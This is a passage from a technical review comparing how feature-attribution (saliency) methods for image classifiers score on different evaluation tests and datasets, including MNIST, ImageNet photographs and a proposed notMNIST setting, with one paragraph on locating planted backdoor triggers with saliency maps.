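In the pointing game, the edge map beat every method that could be scored on all the edited photographs, but in deletion it had no clear lead over random scores. Integrated gradients showed the opposite pattern. Someone who ran only the pointing game, without controls, might have reported occlusion's score of 0.605 as a success.

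The results also depended on the classifier. An earlier version classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no method beat random scores on it. Its output barely changed, so there was little for a map to explain. On that version, Kuturin and colleagues found that changing the filling from blur to the average colour reversed the sign of the advantage for a family of their own methods. They didn't repeat this check on the final classifier, and occlusion's lead may be partly due to both the method and the test using blur.

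Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compared complicated methods with a simple alternative. Several recent versions of integrated gradients use an image generator to find a realistic route from noise to the photograph, instead of fading it in from black. Such a method changes the baseline and the route at once. Kavak and Wachinger separated the two by keeping the noise and drawing a straight line, with no generator. These are averages over three collections of photographs and two networks:

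| Version of integrated gradients | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Route from a diffusion generator | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| Route from a flow generator | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| One noise baseline, straight line | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Sixteen noise baselines, straight lines | 0.090 | 0.458 |

The single noise baseline was significantly better than the flow generator in 23 of 48 comparisons and worse in 5. It was significantly better than the diffusion generator in 40 and worse in none. Most of the benefit therefore came from replacing black with noise. It is unclear whether this would help on digits, because a noise baseline gives credit to empty pixels, as the mid-grey baseline does for the toy 7, and that doesn't improve the score on a deletion test that fills with black.

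The same study shows how a map can succeed by outlining the object. On one of the networks, Kavak and Wachinger measured how similar the map for the correct label was to the map for a random other label, where 1 means identical. Deconvnet scored 0.9999 and guided backpropagation 0.98. The highest-scoring pixels in these methods' maps were still on the object 78% and 84% of the time, respectively.

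A blank map can also be a strong baseline. *EIS IV A Spotlight on Feature Attribution Saliency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a comparison of 16 methods on networks with a planted flaw that makes them give a chosen label whenever a small trigger appears in the image. The score was the average distance between the map and a mask of the trigger. Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time. The comparison also included a blank map, with every value set to zero. If the trigger covers 5% of the image, the blank map's average error is 0.05. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but has stray scores of 0.1 everywhere else has a larger error, 0.095.

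### From digits to letters and photographs

The disagreement between tests seems to carry over from one dataset to another. The rankings of methods often don't.

Gevaert and colleagues compared two closely related methods, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP. DeepSHAP runs DeepLIFT with several reference images and averages the results, which takes much more computing. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60 to 80% of the images by most tests. On CIFAR-10, the two did about equally well. On MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on a majority of images by almost every test. DeepSHAP may do worse on MNIST because the reference images for a digit are other digits, whose strokes move credit onto pixels that are empty in the image being explained.

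FullGrad's ranking also depended on the dataset. Srinivas and Fleuret removed the pixels that each method scored lowest, and the output changed least with FullGrad on ImageNet but with integrated gradients on MNIST. Rescaling each layer's FullGrad map to the same range helped on photographs but hurt on digits.

No attribution experiment on notMNIST has turned up, though one may exist. The nearest evidence comes from *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022), which includes handwritten letters from EMNIST, an extension of MNIST, enlarged to 128 by 128 pixels. The paper splits each map into a part that follows the ways real images vary and a part that doesn't, and argues that only the first part explains anything. It doesn't show how the ranking of methods changes between digits and printed letters.

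The amount of ink is the most predictable difference. For a bold letter that fills half the frame, the limit on the raw image's deletion area rises from 0.27 to 0.55, so copying the image no longer guarantees a good score. Two unrelated maps that share only the letter's outline have a rank correlation of about 0.86, down from 0.985. Removing the lowest-scoring 70% of the pixels removes at least 157 inked ones, whereas with integrated gradients on a typical digit it could remove none. Methods that do well on MNIST mainly because they leave the background dark should therefore lose some of their lead.

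Fonts would affect how much evidence a test provides. An A in one typeface can be almost identical to an A in another, so a thousand letters may contain far fewer than a thousand independent cases. Kuturin and colleagues had this problem with 368 edited photographs that came from only 217 scenes. When they resampled whole scenes instead of single images, their intervals became 5 to 64% wider. A tester could similarly resample groups of similar typefaces instead of single letters. Decorative fonts might also make a test's rankings less consistent from image to image than they are on MNIST.

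Wrong labels would mostly make the methods harder to tell apart. If a clean F is labelled "E" and a good classifier gives "E" almost no probability, the deletion curve for "E" starts near zero and stays there for nearly any map. In a sample of 256 images from the uncleaned part of notMNIST, about 17 would have wrong labels. Explaining the classifier's own prediction instead avoids most of this problem, unless the network has memorised the wrong labels. The shuffled-label networks of Adebayo and colleagues show that networks can memorise a great many.

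Photographs differ from both datasets in ways that tests on small grey images can't reveal. For some tests, Gevaert and colleagues divided each image into about 100 segments. A segment of a large photograph is about 500 pixels, but a segment of a 28-by-28 digit is only about 8, so removing segments from a digit isn't very different from removing pixels. On the large photographs, coarse methods such as Grad-CAM did best on some tests and fine-grained methods such as DeepLIFT did best on others, while on MNIST nearly every method did well.

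Some failures on digits seem to carry over to photographs. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same maps for a right and a wrong label on MNIST, and it had the same weakness on Kavak and Wachinger's photographs, with a much larger network.
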